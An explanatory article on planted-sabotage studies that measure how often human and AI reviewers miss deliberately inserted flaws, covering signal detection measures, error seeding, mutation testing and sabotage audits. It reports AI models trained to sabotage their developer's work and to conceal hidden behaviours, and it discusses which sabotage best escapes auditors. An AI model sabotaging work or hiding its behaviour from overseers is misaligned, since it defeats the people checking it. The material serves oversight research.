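# Planted-sabotage datasets and how often human reviewers miss sabotage

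## What a planted-sabotage study measures

A planted-sabotage study measures how often reviewers miss sabotage. Researchers collect pieces of computer code, or step-by-step records of AI agents' work, and deliberately put harmful changes into some of them. They then give the whole collection to reviewers and count the harmful changes they miss. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, editing files and running commands. Researchers call the record of its actions a trajectory.

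Software firms and AI companies both want to know how often reviewers miss sabotage. Software firms rely on code review, in which one programmer reads another's change before it goes into use, and they want to know whether review would stop a disloyal employee. AI companies let models write research code and monitor other models, and they want to know whether anyone would notice a model working against the company. Past records can't answer either question because they don't include sabotage that everyone missed. Experimenters who plant the sabotage know how much there was to find, so they can measure how much reviewers missed.

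### One study from start to finish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, audits new models before releasing them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that audit would expose a model trying to harm the company.

The researchers used real records of Claude doing coding tasks and answering staff questions inside Anthropic to train three saboteurs. These were versions of Claude that learned to delete data, break code or give unhelpful answers when the work was Anthropic's own. The researchers did not train them to evade the audit, which is why the title includes the word "overt". An item, meaning the thing a reviewer judges, was a whole model in this study, whereas in a study of code review it would be a single code change.

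The team then checked that the sabotage was real. They gave the models tasks held back from training and had another model grade the responses by two standards. The loose standard counted any flaw that might point to sabotage, and every model, including the harmless ones, produced some. The strict standard counted only clear signs, such as a destructive action that no mistake could explain. Only the saboteurs showed such signs, and only sometimes. Without this check, researchers may blame reviewers for missing a change that did no damage.

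The study's clean items were two harmless models that shared the saboteurs' starting point. One was the common base model itself, and the other was that model with further training on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The difficulty of a test depends on its clean items as well as on the sabotage. Both harmless models behaved worse than the publicly released Claude models, and Treutlein and colleagues remark that the saboteurs would have been trivial to pick out from among better-behaved models.

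An automated auditing agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, a human researcher who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and decide which models were saboteurs, without knowing the answer or how the models differed in training. He estimated the probability that each model was a saboteur, giving more than 97% for each of the three saboteurs and less than 50% for each of the two harmless models, so he classified all five correctly.

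Catching three out of three models is a good result on a very small test. A reviewer who catches only 37% of such models in the long run would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

Studies of code review follow the same steps with smaller items and more people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They described each bug as if they had just found it in review, and raters later used these descriptions as an answer key to judge whether a review had found that particular bug. The team also trained classifiers to tell whether code had been altered, to check that the edits weren't obvious, and small classifiers performed poorly.

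Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) wrote new code for *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* so that no participant could already know it. The code was a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations, with two versions. One put text from the user straight into a database query, which allows a well-known attack called SQL injection. The other accepted a quantity from the user without checking its limits, so a user could profit by entering a negative number. Two senior developers checked that the change had no unintended faults, and nine people tried out the experiment before it opened. Of the 472 people who visited the study's web page, 146 completed a usable review. Each received one version at random, and nobody learned beforehand that the study was about security. To score the reviews, one author classified every remark as detection or no detection,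 then rechecked most of them with a colleague.

Of the 80 people who received the SQL injection, 52 found it, and of the 66 who received the unchecked quantity, 14 did. No one received a version without a vulnerability, which limits the conclusions these figures support.

### Sabotage, bugs, vulnerabilities and backdoors

The participants in that experiment looked at code with a planted vulnerability, and OpenAI's reviewers looked at code with planted bugs. Whether either counts as sabotage depends on intent, which the code does not show.

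A bug is a mistake. A vulnerability is any weakness that an attacker can exploit, however it got there. Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* defines a backdoor more narrowly, as something that an implementer intentionally puts into a system without the user's knowledge, and that undermines the security the user expects by giving access to functions or information that should be off limits. In these studies, sabotage is a harmful change that somebody makes on purpose and tries to pass off as innocent work. A change that ruins an experiment or loses a dataset counts as sabotage even if it doesn't give anyone access.

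Identical code can be a bug, a backdoor or sabotage, depending on the programmer's intent. A missing check on a quantity is a bug if the programmer forgot it, and also a vulnerability because a user can exploit it. It is a backdoor if the programmer left it out in order to use the gap later, and sabotage if the aim was to cost the employer money while appearing careless.

Sources differ on how well a reader of code can tell whether a flaw was deliberate. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) sorted fifty documented flaws partly by whether someone had introduced them deliberately. They accepted that a malicious flaw could pass for an accident, but thought that people could usually tell the two apart, since Trojan horses (programs that pose as a useful service while abusing the user's rights) are rarely written by accident. GitHub's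 *Securing the world's software* (2021) says that a good backdoor can look exactly like an ordinary programming error, and that investigators need outside evidence such as a hijacked account. Thomas and Francillon likewise suggest looking through a project's version history to show that a backdoor was part of the developer's design.

Landwehr and his co-authors have a point about whole programs, but GitHub's view seems safer for changes of a few lines, and reviewers mostly see small changes. Experimenters who plant a flaw know it was deliberate. Unclear intent is still a problem for the reviewers and for anyone who wants to apply their results to real sabotage, because a reviewer who reports a missing check has found the flaw but may well believe it was an honest mistake.

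### The four rates

The catch rate is the share of sabotaged items that reviewers detect under a stated scoring rule, and the miss rate is one minus the catch rate. The false alarm rate is the share of clean items that reviewers wrongly report as sabotaged. The base rate, which psychologists call prevalence, is the share of all items that are sabotaged. Here are the figures for the audit of Claude models and for the two versions of the vacation program, with the planted vulnerabilities counted as sabotage.

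| What reviewers examined | Catch rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Claude models | 100% (3 of 3) | 0% | 0% (0 of 2) | 60% |
| Code with SQL injection | 65% (52 of 80) | 35% | unknown | 100% |
| Code with unchecked quantity | 21% (14 of 66) | 79% | unknown | 100% |

The 80 in the middle row are 80 people who read the same piece of code, so the 65% describes how a range of developers dealt with one flaw. In the audit, one person judged several models, so the 100% describes how he dealt with three saboteurs. Neither figure covers both a range of reviewers and a range of sabotage.

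None of these base rates resembles those in ordinary work. GitHub found that 17% of a random sample of 521 public vulnerability notices concerned openly malicious behaviour. Such behaviour accounted for only 0.2% of the alerts GitHub sent to developers, because the malicious packages had few users. Both percentages cover only flaws that somebody had already found. Most code changes contain no vulnerability, so the malicious share of all changes must be far smaller.

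### Sensitivity and criterion

Reviewers can raise their catch rate by reporting more problems, without getting any better at reviewing. In the reviews McAleese and colleagues collected, those that listed more problems were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include trivial or imaginary bugs. A test without clean items can't distinguish skilled reviewers from merely suspicious ones.

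Signal detection theory measures a reviewer's skill at detecting sabotage separately from their readiness to raise an alarm. It assumes that every item leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion, and that the reviewer raises an alarm when suspicion passes a certain threshold. Suspicion varies among clean items, since honest code can look odd. It also varies among sabotaged items, where it is higher on average if the reviewer has some skill, and the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. A reviewer with a positive c wants a lot of evidence before raising an alarm, while one with a negative c raises it readily.

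Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas for both. With H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. It turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84.

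Two reviewers can be equally good at telling sabotaged work from clean work even if one misses twice as much sabotage. If Ann catches 80% of sabotaged items and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones, her d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68, and her c is 0. If Ben catches 60% and wrongly flags 7.6%, his d′ is 0.25 − (−1.43), which is also 1.68, but his c is 0.59. Ben needs more evidence before he flags an item, and if he needed less, he would score the same as Ann. A third reviewer, Carl, flags 80% of all items, whether sabotaged or clean. He has the same catch rate as Ann, but he can't tell the two kinds of item apart, so his d′ is zero.

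Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in the criterion, so remedies for failing sensitivity would not help. An overall accuracy score can hide a difference in criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models that had to decide when a request called for a software tool. Their balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to the cases for and against using the tool, were 0.65 and 0.64. Yet one model rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most requests, including many that did not call for it.

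Changing the criterion leaves d′ unchanged only if both distributions of suspicion are normal and equally wide. Researchers can check this with graded confidence ratings but not with yes-or-no verdicts, which is a good reason to collect the ratings. Dong and colleagues also point out that a value of the criterion c from items with yes-or-no labels is relative to the mix of items in that test. Ben's 0.59 therefore doesn't show how cautious he would be with other material.

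Small studies have another problem, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Bowman made three catches out of three and no false alarms out of two, so his d′ is infinite. One standard correction adds half a case to the catches and to the false alarms, and one case to each total. This changes his rates to 87.5% and 16.7% and gives a d′ of about 2.1. With only five items, though, much of that value comes from the correction, so it isn't reliable.

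### Whose miss rate?

The miss rate for the three saboteurs was zero with Bowman in the loop. The automated auditing agent alone found only one of them, a miss rate of two thirds. It had usually marked the incriminating transcripts correctly but left them out of its overall report, which summarized thousands of transcripts.

A miss rate, then, belongs to a stated saboteur, a stated reviewer and a stated setting. "Developers miss 35% of vulnerabilities" is not a finding of the vacation experiment. The finding is that 35% of a group of volunteers, most of them with at least three years of professional experience and none of them warned about security, missed one SQL injection in one short Java program. These are the choices that fix the terms of such a statement:

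- Researchers choose the kind of fault to plant, and it may be easier or harder to see than the faults that turn up in real work.
- Somebody has to write the sabotage, and a contractor, a security expert and a language model will not write the same kind.
- The base rate is also up to the researchers, and reviewers who seldom meet sabotage tend to demand more evidence before they raise an alarm.
- Disclosure, meaning what participants hear beforehand about the planted sabotage, can matter enormously: in an experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, merely asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability.
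- Reviewers differ in experience, time and tools; OpenAI's had a median of five years with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about fifty minutes on each item.
- Finally there is the scoring rule, under which a catch may be anything from a vague complaint about the right file to an exact account of the planted change and a judgment that someone made it on purpose.

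## How planted faults differ from real ones

Software engineers planted faults in programs long before anyone did so to study sabotage. They wanted to estimate how many real faults they had yet to find. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, traces this method, known as error seeding, to a suggestion by H. D. Mills. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by releasing a known number of marked fish and checking what share of the next catch is marked. Similarly, an engineer plants a known number of faults and gives the program to testers who don't know which faults were planted.

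If the engineer plants S faults, and the testers find s of these along with n real ones, the estimated number of real faults in the program is:

N = n × S / s

Suppose the engineer plants 100 faults and the testers find 60 of them, plus 30 real faults. If those 30 are also 60% of the real faults, the program started with 50 real faults and 20 remain.

The formula assumes that testers catch real faults at the same rate as planted ones, s/S. If they catch real faults half as often, the 30 they found are 30% of the total, so the program had 100 real faults and 70 remain. If they catch real faults one and a half times as often, the program had about 33 and only about 3 remain. Using a catch rate for planted sabotage to predict how often reviewers would catch real sabotage relies on the same assumption.

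The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) compares using planted faults to estimate the number of real ones to using marked chub to estimate the number of trout in a lake. The estimate is reliable only if both kinds are equally easy to catch. A biologist can solve this problem by marking some trout, but a tester who has found a real fault can't forget it and search again.

Unequal difficulty can bias an estimate of the number of faults in either direction, as *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* explains for a variant without planted faults. Two people debug the same program separately, and the faults they both find take the place of planted ones. The estimate is too low if some faults are easy for everybody, because the two lists overlap heavily, and too high if the two people search in different ways, because the lists overlap little.

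Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) dropped the assumption that real and planted faults are equally hard to find. Their estimate relies on knowing the ratio between the rates at which the two kinds are found, which is hard to determine. They also examined how much the estimate depends on that ratio.

### Real faults, hand-written faults and mutants

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an early test of whether planted errors are about as hard to find as a program's own. Researchers took 17 independently written Pascal programs that did the same job and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. They measured difficulty by the average time before a version failed. Both planted errors and the programs' own errors could be arbitrarily hard to find, which the researchers took as support for roughly equal difficulty. I think this is weak support,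 since two groups can cover the same range and still differ on average. Errors of the same type also varied widely in difficulty, and planted errors occasionally corrected existing ones.

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared real faults with two artificial kinds, hand-written faults and mutants. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small change made by machine under a fixed rule, such as swapping one arithmetic operator for another or deleting a statement.

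The real faults came from Space, a European Space Agency program of about 5,900 lines, whose developers had corrected 38 faults during testing and use. The hand-written faults came from seven much smaller programs. Ten people, mostly unaware of each other's work, had written these faults and tried to make them as realistic as possible. Andrews and colleagues generated mutants of all eight programs. For each program, they drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests and recorded which faults each suite detected. Each test ran the program on a chosen input and checked the output.

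On Space, the median suite detected 76% of the real faults and 75% of the mutants. On the seven small programs, suites detected hand-written faults less often than mutants, by an average of 22 percentage points (range 6 to 34). No program had both real and hand-written faults, so the two can be compared only indirectly, by how hard each was to detect relative to mutants. Hand-written faults were probably harder to detect than real ones, since they were harder than mutants and real faults were about as hard as mutants. This inference is reasonable, but the real faults all came from one program.

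The way the hand-written faults were selected also made them hard to detect. The researchers who first assembled them discarded about 38% of the suggested faults because too many tests detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. The catch rate on the rest therefore depends on those cut-offs as well as on the skill of the people who wrote the faults. Andrews and colleagues add that people probably find it difficult to judge how detectable a planted fault is.

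Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults from five Java programs, totalling 321,000 lines, alongside about 230,000 mutants. For each real fault, they took a test that exposes it and checked whether adding that test to the existing suite also caught mutants the suite had missed. It did for 73% of the faults. For another 17%, no obvious rule for making small changes would have produced a suitable mutant, most often because the programmer had got a whole algorithm wrong. The remaining 10% or so would have needed new or stronger rules.

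Just and colleagues found that test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code each suite ran. This is good evidence that mutants can rank test suites, but not that suites catch mutants and real faults at the same rate, and the researchers explicitly avoid interpreting the absolute rates. Planted sabotage could similarly show correctly that one team of reviewers is better than another while giving the wrong miss rate for both. The ranking is open to some doubt too, because Just and colleagues describe a replication of the Space study that used a different tool for making mutants and found only a weak correlation.

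Neither study had people read code, so both provide limited evidence about reviewers. Tests detect faults through a program's behavior, while reviewers have to notice them in the code. For example, changing "<" to "<=" adds one character, which a reader may miss but a test of the boundary value will always catch. A reader can also notice a misleading comment, which no test will detect. According to *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, the case for mutants depends on their behaving like real faults, even where they look quite different. How a fault looks matters a great deal to a human reviewer, so results from test suites can't establish that planted and real faults are equally easy to see.

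### AI reviewers on planted and real bugs

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) warns that tests with planted defects can overstate detection rates. He had an AI model check short financial briefs containing planted wrong figures. He had planned to compare these with natural errors, but the model that drafted the briefs made none in 140 attempts. For the warning, he cites *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), which gave both planted and real bugs to five language models.

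The planted set had 100 items. A script inserted known bugs into small pieces of realistic code, for instance by removing a check for missing data, and the median change was 5 lines long. The real set had 50 bug-fixing pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) from eight well-known open-source repositories, with a median length of 117 lines.

Kumar and colleagues scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's reports that match a known issue) and recall (the share of known issues that the model reports). F1 is high only when both are high. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model on the real set, scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The other four scored between 0.75 and 0.81 on planted bugs and 0.05 or less on real ones.

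This drop can't all be attributed to planting, because the planted changes were also much shorter than the real ones. Kumar and colleagues treat length as the main cause, but their data can't separate the effect of length from the effect of being real. Every planted change was 40 lines or shorter, and their counts by length imply that 48 of the 50 real changes were longer than that.

The answer key for the real items was also poor. The researchers generated it automatically, treating the lines that each fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. Programmers often tidy code while fixing it, so some of those lines were probably never faulty, as the paper acknowledges. And if the models read the fixes as the programmers had submitted them, they were reviewing changes that removed bugs.

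A check on a separate benchmark suggests that these problems matter. The benchmark's 50 pull requests were also real, but people wrote its list of 136 issues that reviewers should raise.

| Items | Source of the answer key | F1 of Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 planted bugs | The script that planted them | 0.85 |
| 50 real bug fixes | Lines changed by each fix | 0.07 |
| 50 real pull requests from the separate benchmark | Issues described by people | 0.36 |

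When people wrote the answer key, the model scored more than five times as high on real code and reported 41% of the known issues. The projects and the judging also differed, so the answer key may not explain all of the improvement. The model still scored less than half as high on real code as on planted bugs. I think the warning that planted bugs overstate performance still holds, but a twelvefold gap is a poor guide to how much they overstate it.

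Hand-written faults were harder to detect than real ones in one study, while machine-planted bugs were easier in another. These results can both be true because planting a fault does not by itself make it easy or hard to detect. The hand-written faults had been filtered, which removed many of the easy ones, and tests were used to detect them. Kumar and colleagues planted familiar bugs in a few lines of code, with little else to read, and compared them with bugs in long changes spread over several files. In the program Space, which contained both artificial and real faults and used the same tests for both, the difference almost disappeared. Researchers who want to know whether their own planted faults are easier or harder to detect than real ones therefore have to compare the two in similar surroundings.

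### How one experiment chose its flaws

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) took more care than most studies over what it planted. It examined how an automated review affects the human review that follows, using 72 reviews completed by 29 developers. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 programs, with between one and seven in each. The programs were Java and Python versions of six small applications, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game.

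Tufano and colleagues based their mix of planted issues on Mäntylä and Lassenius's taxonomy of what reviewers find in practice. Mäntylä and Lassenius found that 77% of issues made code harder to maintain, for example through poor documentation, and 23% made it do the wrong thing. The planted shares were 78% and 22% in Java, and 64% and 36% in Python. The 48 planted issues covered 73% of the types in the taxonomy. Tufano and colleagues left out formatting issues, because conventions differ between projects, and very obvious faults, such as those that crash the program, because a developer would be unlikely to submit such code for review.

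This is a sensible way to choose ordinary flaws, and it gives other researchers a stated standard to copy. However, a taxonomy of issues that reviewers found can't include the kinds they habitually miss, so choosing flaws to match it may make a test too easy. Leaving out obvious faults makes the test harder, and we can't tell from the design alone which effect is larger.

A study of sabotage would also need a different mix of issues. Most of the 48 issues would do an employer little harm, whereas saboteurs choose where to strike, some with more skill than others. Matching planted sabotage to honest mistakes is still useful, since sabotage in these studies is meant to pass for innocent work. But a match only shows that a change could pass for a mistake, not how often saboteurs would make it.

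### Traces that planting leaves

Even well-chosen faults can contain clues that make them easier to catch. In Lijo's experiment, some of the planted errors replaced one company's figure with another's, so the same number appeared twice in the brief. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these, against 44% to 67% of the other kinds. The duplicate was a clue even to a reader who didn't know the figure was wrong. A real mix-up between companies could leave the same clue, but such clues inflate the catch rate when they appear more often in the test than in real work.

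A planted fault may also differ in style from the code around it. Someone editing a stranger's program may name things or write comments differently, and a reviewer may notice the change in style without understanding what the new lines do. The reviewer then gets credit for catching a fault they would have missed if the file's usual author had written it.

Many studies also plant exactly one fault in each item, as Kumar and colleagues did. A reviewer who works this out, or gets used to it, can stop reading after finding a fault and keep looking if they haven't found one. Reviewers can't rely on this with real changes, which may contain several flaws or none. Tufano and colleagues varied the number of faults, but every one of their programs had at least one.

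Researchers sometimes check the quality of the code before planting faults in it. Tufano and colleagues had two team members and a professional developer review every program first to ensure high quality. This helps in a study that asks how many known issues people find, because fewer stray flaws confuse the scoring. In a study of sabotage, it can make the task far too easy, because if the clean items contain nothing odd, any oddity is a sign of sabotage.

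Tidying the clean items can greatly increase a reviewer's measured skill. Ann, the imaginary reviewer with a d′ of 1.68, wrongly flagged 20% of clean items. Suppose the researchers tidy those items and she now flags only 5% of them, while her catch rate stays at 80%. Her d′ rises to about 2.5, although she is no better at recognising sabotage. The audit of Claude models partly avoided this problem because its harmless models misbehaved too.

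### Checks on realism

Researchers can guard against these problems before any reviewer sees the material. They should begin by proving that each planted change does harm. Just and colleagues accepted a real fault only if some test failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one, and they inspected the failing tests to confirm that the fault caused the failures. They could reproduce the fault for only 437 of 1,179 candidate bug fixes.

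*Fault-Based Testing* shows how a harmless change can distort a catch rate. In its example, a test suite catches one of four mutants, a rate of 25%. One of the other three behaves exactly like the original program, so no test could have caught it, and the true rate is one in three. Planted errors have sometimes corrected existing ones, so researchers need to check that even a change meant to do damage actually does. For an agent trajectory, they can compare the final files with those an honest run would have left.

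The best clean counterpart to a sabotaged item is the same item without the sabotage. Just and colleagues built 357 similar pairs of faulty and fixed code. Programmers often mix a bug fix with new features or reorganised code, so the researchers removed these other changes by hand until the two versions differed only by the fault. In a study of sabotage, each reviewer should see only one version from a pair, because comparing the two would reveal the sabotage. Both versions should keep the clumsy names, stale comments and minor bugs of the original. If a reviewer flags the clean version because of one of these flaws, that is a false alarm that could also occur at work.

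The remaining check is a blind test of whether experts can tell planted flaws from natural ones. Researchers collect natural flaws from similar code, mix them with an equal number of planted ones, show experts where each flaw is, and ask which ones were planted. If the experts do no better than chance, the planted flaws carry no trace that they can recognise. McAleese and colleagues ran a different test, in which small classifiers had to tell altered code from unaltered code. A classifier might pass that test just by detecting the bug. In the blind test every example has a flaw, so experts can only rely on signs of planting.

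Small blind tests prove little. An expert who gets 10 out of 20 right could be guessing, but could also have a true accuracy of about 70%. A planted flaw that looks natural once somebody has pointed it out can still be much easier or harder to find than real ones. The ten people who wrote faults for the seven small programs aimed for realism, but test suites still caught their faults less often than they caught mutants. To measure this difference in difficulty, researchers have to give reviewers natural and planted flaws in the same kind of item and compare the catch rates. They also have to remember that their natural flaws are ones somebody has already found.

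## Who writes the sabotage and how skilled they are

Sam Bowman caught every saboteur in Anthropic's audit of five Claude models. Later that year, a different group of auditors did little better than guess in a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). One expert researcher carried out ten small research projects honestly, then redid six of them once and three of them twice with planted sabotage. Each test item was the full record of one attempt, including the code, the logs and the final report.

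Twenty-five auditors had ninety minutes for each item and could use AI tools. They were more suspicious of a randomly chosen sabotaged item than of a randomly chosen honest one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of the cases where they could have.

The saboteurs' skill probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it because the two tests also used different material and different reviewers. Nobody had trained Anthropic's saboteurs to hide their sabotage, while Redwood's researcher was trying to mislead the auditors and had unlimited time to think.

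### What skill consists of

A saboteur's skill depends on conditions that the study's designer sets: how well the saboteur knows the work and the reviewers, how much time they have, how many failed attempts they can discard, and what they gain by going unnoticed.

Redwood's researcher knew the work very well, having finished the honest version of each project before sabotaging it. This was an advantage because the results were hard to foresee. Before six of the projects, the researcher and several colleagues predicted the results, and only about 40% of their predictions were fully correct. The researcher also changed plans after seeing the honest results, and only five of ten sabotaged versions used the first idea in the original plan. An employee who has worked on a codebase for years may know as much, but a contractor who edits a stranger's program won't. Shenoy and colleagues didn't test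 a saboteur without this knowledge, so they couldn't measure how much it lowered the catch rate.

OpenAI gave the contractors who inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT access to an AI critic, and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for AI critics and for the research team. The critics of 2024 were far weaker than current models, so the same rule would be much harder for a contractor to meet today. Practising against an AI helps contractors get bugs past human reviewers only if people and the AI tend to miss the same bugs.

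The Underhanded C Contest rewards going unnoticed more directly. Scott Craver, a professor at Binghamton University, has run it since 2005, according to the contest's *FAQ*. Entrants write a short C program that looks innocent but secretly misbehaves. In *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* (2014), Craver offers more points for short, readable code and for flaws that could pass for honest mistakes even once found. He also gives points for humour, which a real saboteur has no reason to include. Entrants had about two months and competed for a $200 gift certificate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, sponsored the next contest, which offered a $1,000 prize according to its announcement, *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*.

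Here is how the four kinds of author compare:

| Author | Knowledge of the work | Knowledge of the reviewers | Time | Discarded attempts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's researcher | Had done each project honestly | No audit results when rating an item | Days or weeks | Could rework an item but had to attack | Assigned role in the study |
| OpenAI's contractors | Edited code that ChatGPT wrote | Could consult an AI critic | Short edits to one answer | Asked to keep bugs the critic sometimes missed | Pay for the work |
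| Contest entrants | Wrote the whole program | Knew the scoring rules | About two months | Any number of private drafts | Prize and publicity |
| Anthropic's saboteur models | Had learned internal company information | No training on the audit | A normal response to each prompt | None | None for going unnoticed |

When the author is an AI model, researchers can change only the last of these conditions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour into a model with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either examples of keeping quiet or both such examples and penalties for confessing. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour,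 and it succeeded if any guess was right.

With the most effective tool, the investigator succeeded in 87% of its attempts on document-trained models that had only seen examples of keeping quiet, and in 83% on those also penalised for confessing. Across all four groups of models, its success rate with this tool was 58%, which implies about 31% for models trained on demonstrations if the groups count equally. On those models, penalising confessions removed most of the tool's advantage over ordinary chat. These figures are not human miss rates, because the investigator was an AI and few of the behaviours were sabotage. They show that the same investigator can do very well or poorly at finding the same 14 behaviours, depending on how the models were trained.

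### Why contests don't produce a catch rate

Talented people work hard to make contest entries look innocent, but the contest itself doesn't measure how often reviewers miss the flaws. Craver asks entrants to send an explanation along with their code, so the judges usually know where the flaw is. They can assess how elegant and deniable it is, but not how likely they would have been to find it unaided. There are also no clean entries, so the contest can't provide a false alarm rate.

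Craver received more than 40 entries in 2013 and said they were a lot to judge, especially because some entrants gave no hints about their bugs. This suggests that some flaws were hard to find even for someone who knew every program contained one. To measure a catch rate, researchers would have to mix the entries with honest solutions to the same task and give them to programmers who hadn't seen the explanations.

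They would also have to decide which entries to use. The winning entry shows what the best of 40 volunteers can do, while the whole set is closer to what a typical volunteer can do, so the catch rate for one is a poor guide to the catch rate for the other.

### The typical saboteur and the best one

A firm might want to know how much sabotage its reviewers would miss from typical disloyal employees, and how much they would miss from the most capable one. Studies often report a single miss rate without specifying which of these it estimates.

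The item-response model, which psychologists use to analyse exams, makes the difference easy to see. It gives each reviewer a skill, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, and takes the chance of a catch to be:

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises towards 100% as skill exceeds difficulty and falls towards zero as difficulty exceeds skill.

Suppose a study contains equal numbers of easy, medium and hard items, and an average reviewer catches 90%, 70% and 50% of them respectively. The study reports a catch rate of 70%, which is right for a saboteur whose work falls into the three groups equally often. If a saboteur can avoid the easy and medium items, the reviewer misses 50% of the sabotage instead of the 30% implied by the study.

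If we set the average reviewer's θ at 0, these catch rates correspond to difficulties of −2.2, −0.85 and 0. The model then predicts how a weaker and a stronger reviewer would do on the same items:

| Reviewer | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rate the study would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (θ = −1) | 77% | 46% | 27% | 50% |
| Average (θ = 0) | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Stronger (θ = 1) | 96% | 86% | 73% | 85% |

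An average reviewer who sees only hard items scores 50%, the same as a weaker reviewer who sees the full mixture, so researchers can't tell from the scores alone who is better. To compare reviewers from separate studies, they need the studies to share some items or some reviewers.

In the model, writing extra drafts also helps a saboteur who can always tell which one is hardest to catch. Suppose each draft is equally likely to be easy, medium or hard to catch. The average reviewer catches the sabotage 70% of the time if the saboteur submits their only draft, 61% if they write two and submit the harder one, and 57% if they write three and submit the hardest. A saboteur who can't tell which draft is hardest is still caught 70% of the time, however many they write.

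The model does not account for false alarms or for items that are hard for one reviewer but easy for another, and both matter for sabotage. In Redwood's test, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two planted flaws that no human found even partially, while people fully identified one that every AI auditor missed. A saboteur who picks the items hardest for people may therefore pick some that an AI finds easily.

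### Rating difficulty in advance

Researchers will overestimate the miss rate against the best saboteur if they base it on the item that reviewers caught least often, because some items escape by luck. Suppose a study has twelve equally hard items, five people review each one, and every reviewer has a 50% chance of catching it. There is a 32% chance that at least one item escapes all five reviewers. Researchers can avoid this mistake by deciding which items are hard before they see the results, or by retesting the apparently hard ones with new reviewers.

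Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and firms that send their staff fake ones already rate their difficulty in advance. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), in *A Phish Scale*, point out that security managers worry when click rates are high or change between exercises, but argue that managers should expect this because some emails are harder to spot than others. Their employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a guide to the rating method (NIST, 2023).

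The rating combines the number of cues that might give an email away with how well its content fits the recipient's work. Infosec Institute's *The Phish Scale* lists the combinations:

| Cues in the email | Good fit with the recipient's work | Medium fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
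| Many | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Does Phishing Training Work?*, found that people clicked more often on phishing emails rated harder to detect. Researchers could try rating sabotaged code in a similar way, based on how many visible clues a change contains and how well it fits the programmer's assigned task. As with any difficulty scale, they would then need to check that reviewers miss the changes rated harder more often.

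Redwood's researcher used a simpler rating, scoring each finished attack from 0 to 4 for how easy it would be to catch. Across eleven items, these scores correlated at 0.53 with how well the auditors identified the flaws. That is moderately good, but leaving out a single project could move it anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64. Shenoy and colleagues also asked nine AI models to forecast the auditors' success. The models' forecasts had correlations from −0.05 to 0.71, and three models did better than the person who had written the sabotage.

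Reports that departed further from the honest result attracted hardly any more suspicion, with a correlation of 0.10 across twelve items. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that their most harmful items are the easiest to catch.

The ratings suggest how auditors would have done if the researcher had used only the attacks that seemed hardest to catch. Auditors averaged 24.7% overall on a score that gives half credit for a partial diagnosis and extra weight to the most important flaws, but they scored zero on the two attacks with the lowest ratings. Their suspicion did not fall, however, as the chance that an auditor was more suspicious of a sabotaged item than of an honest one was 75% for these two attacks, compared with 59% overall.

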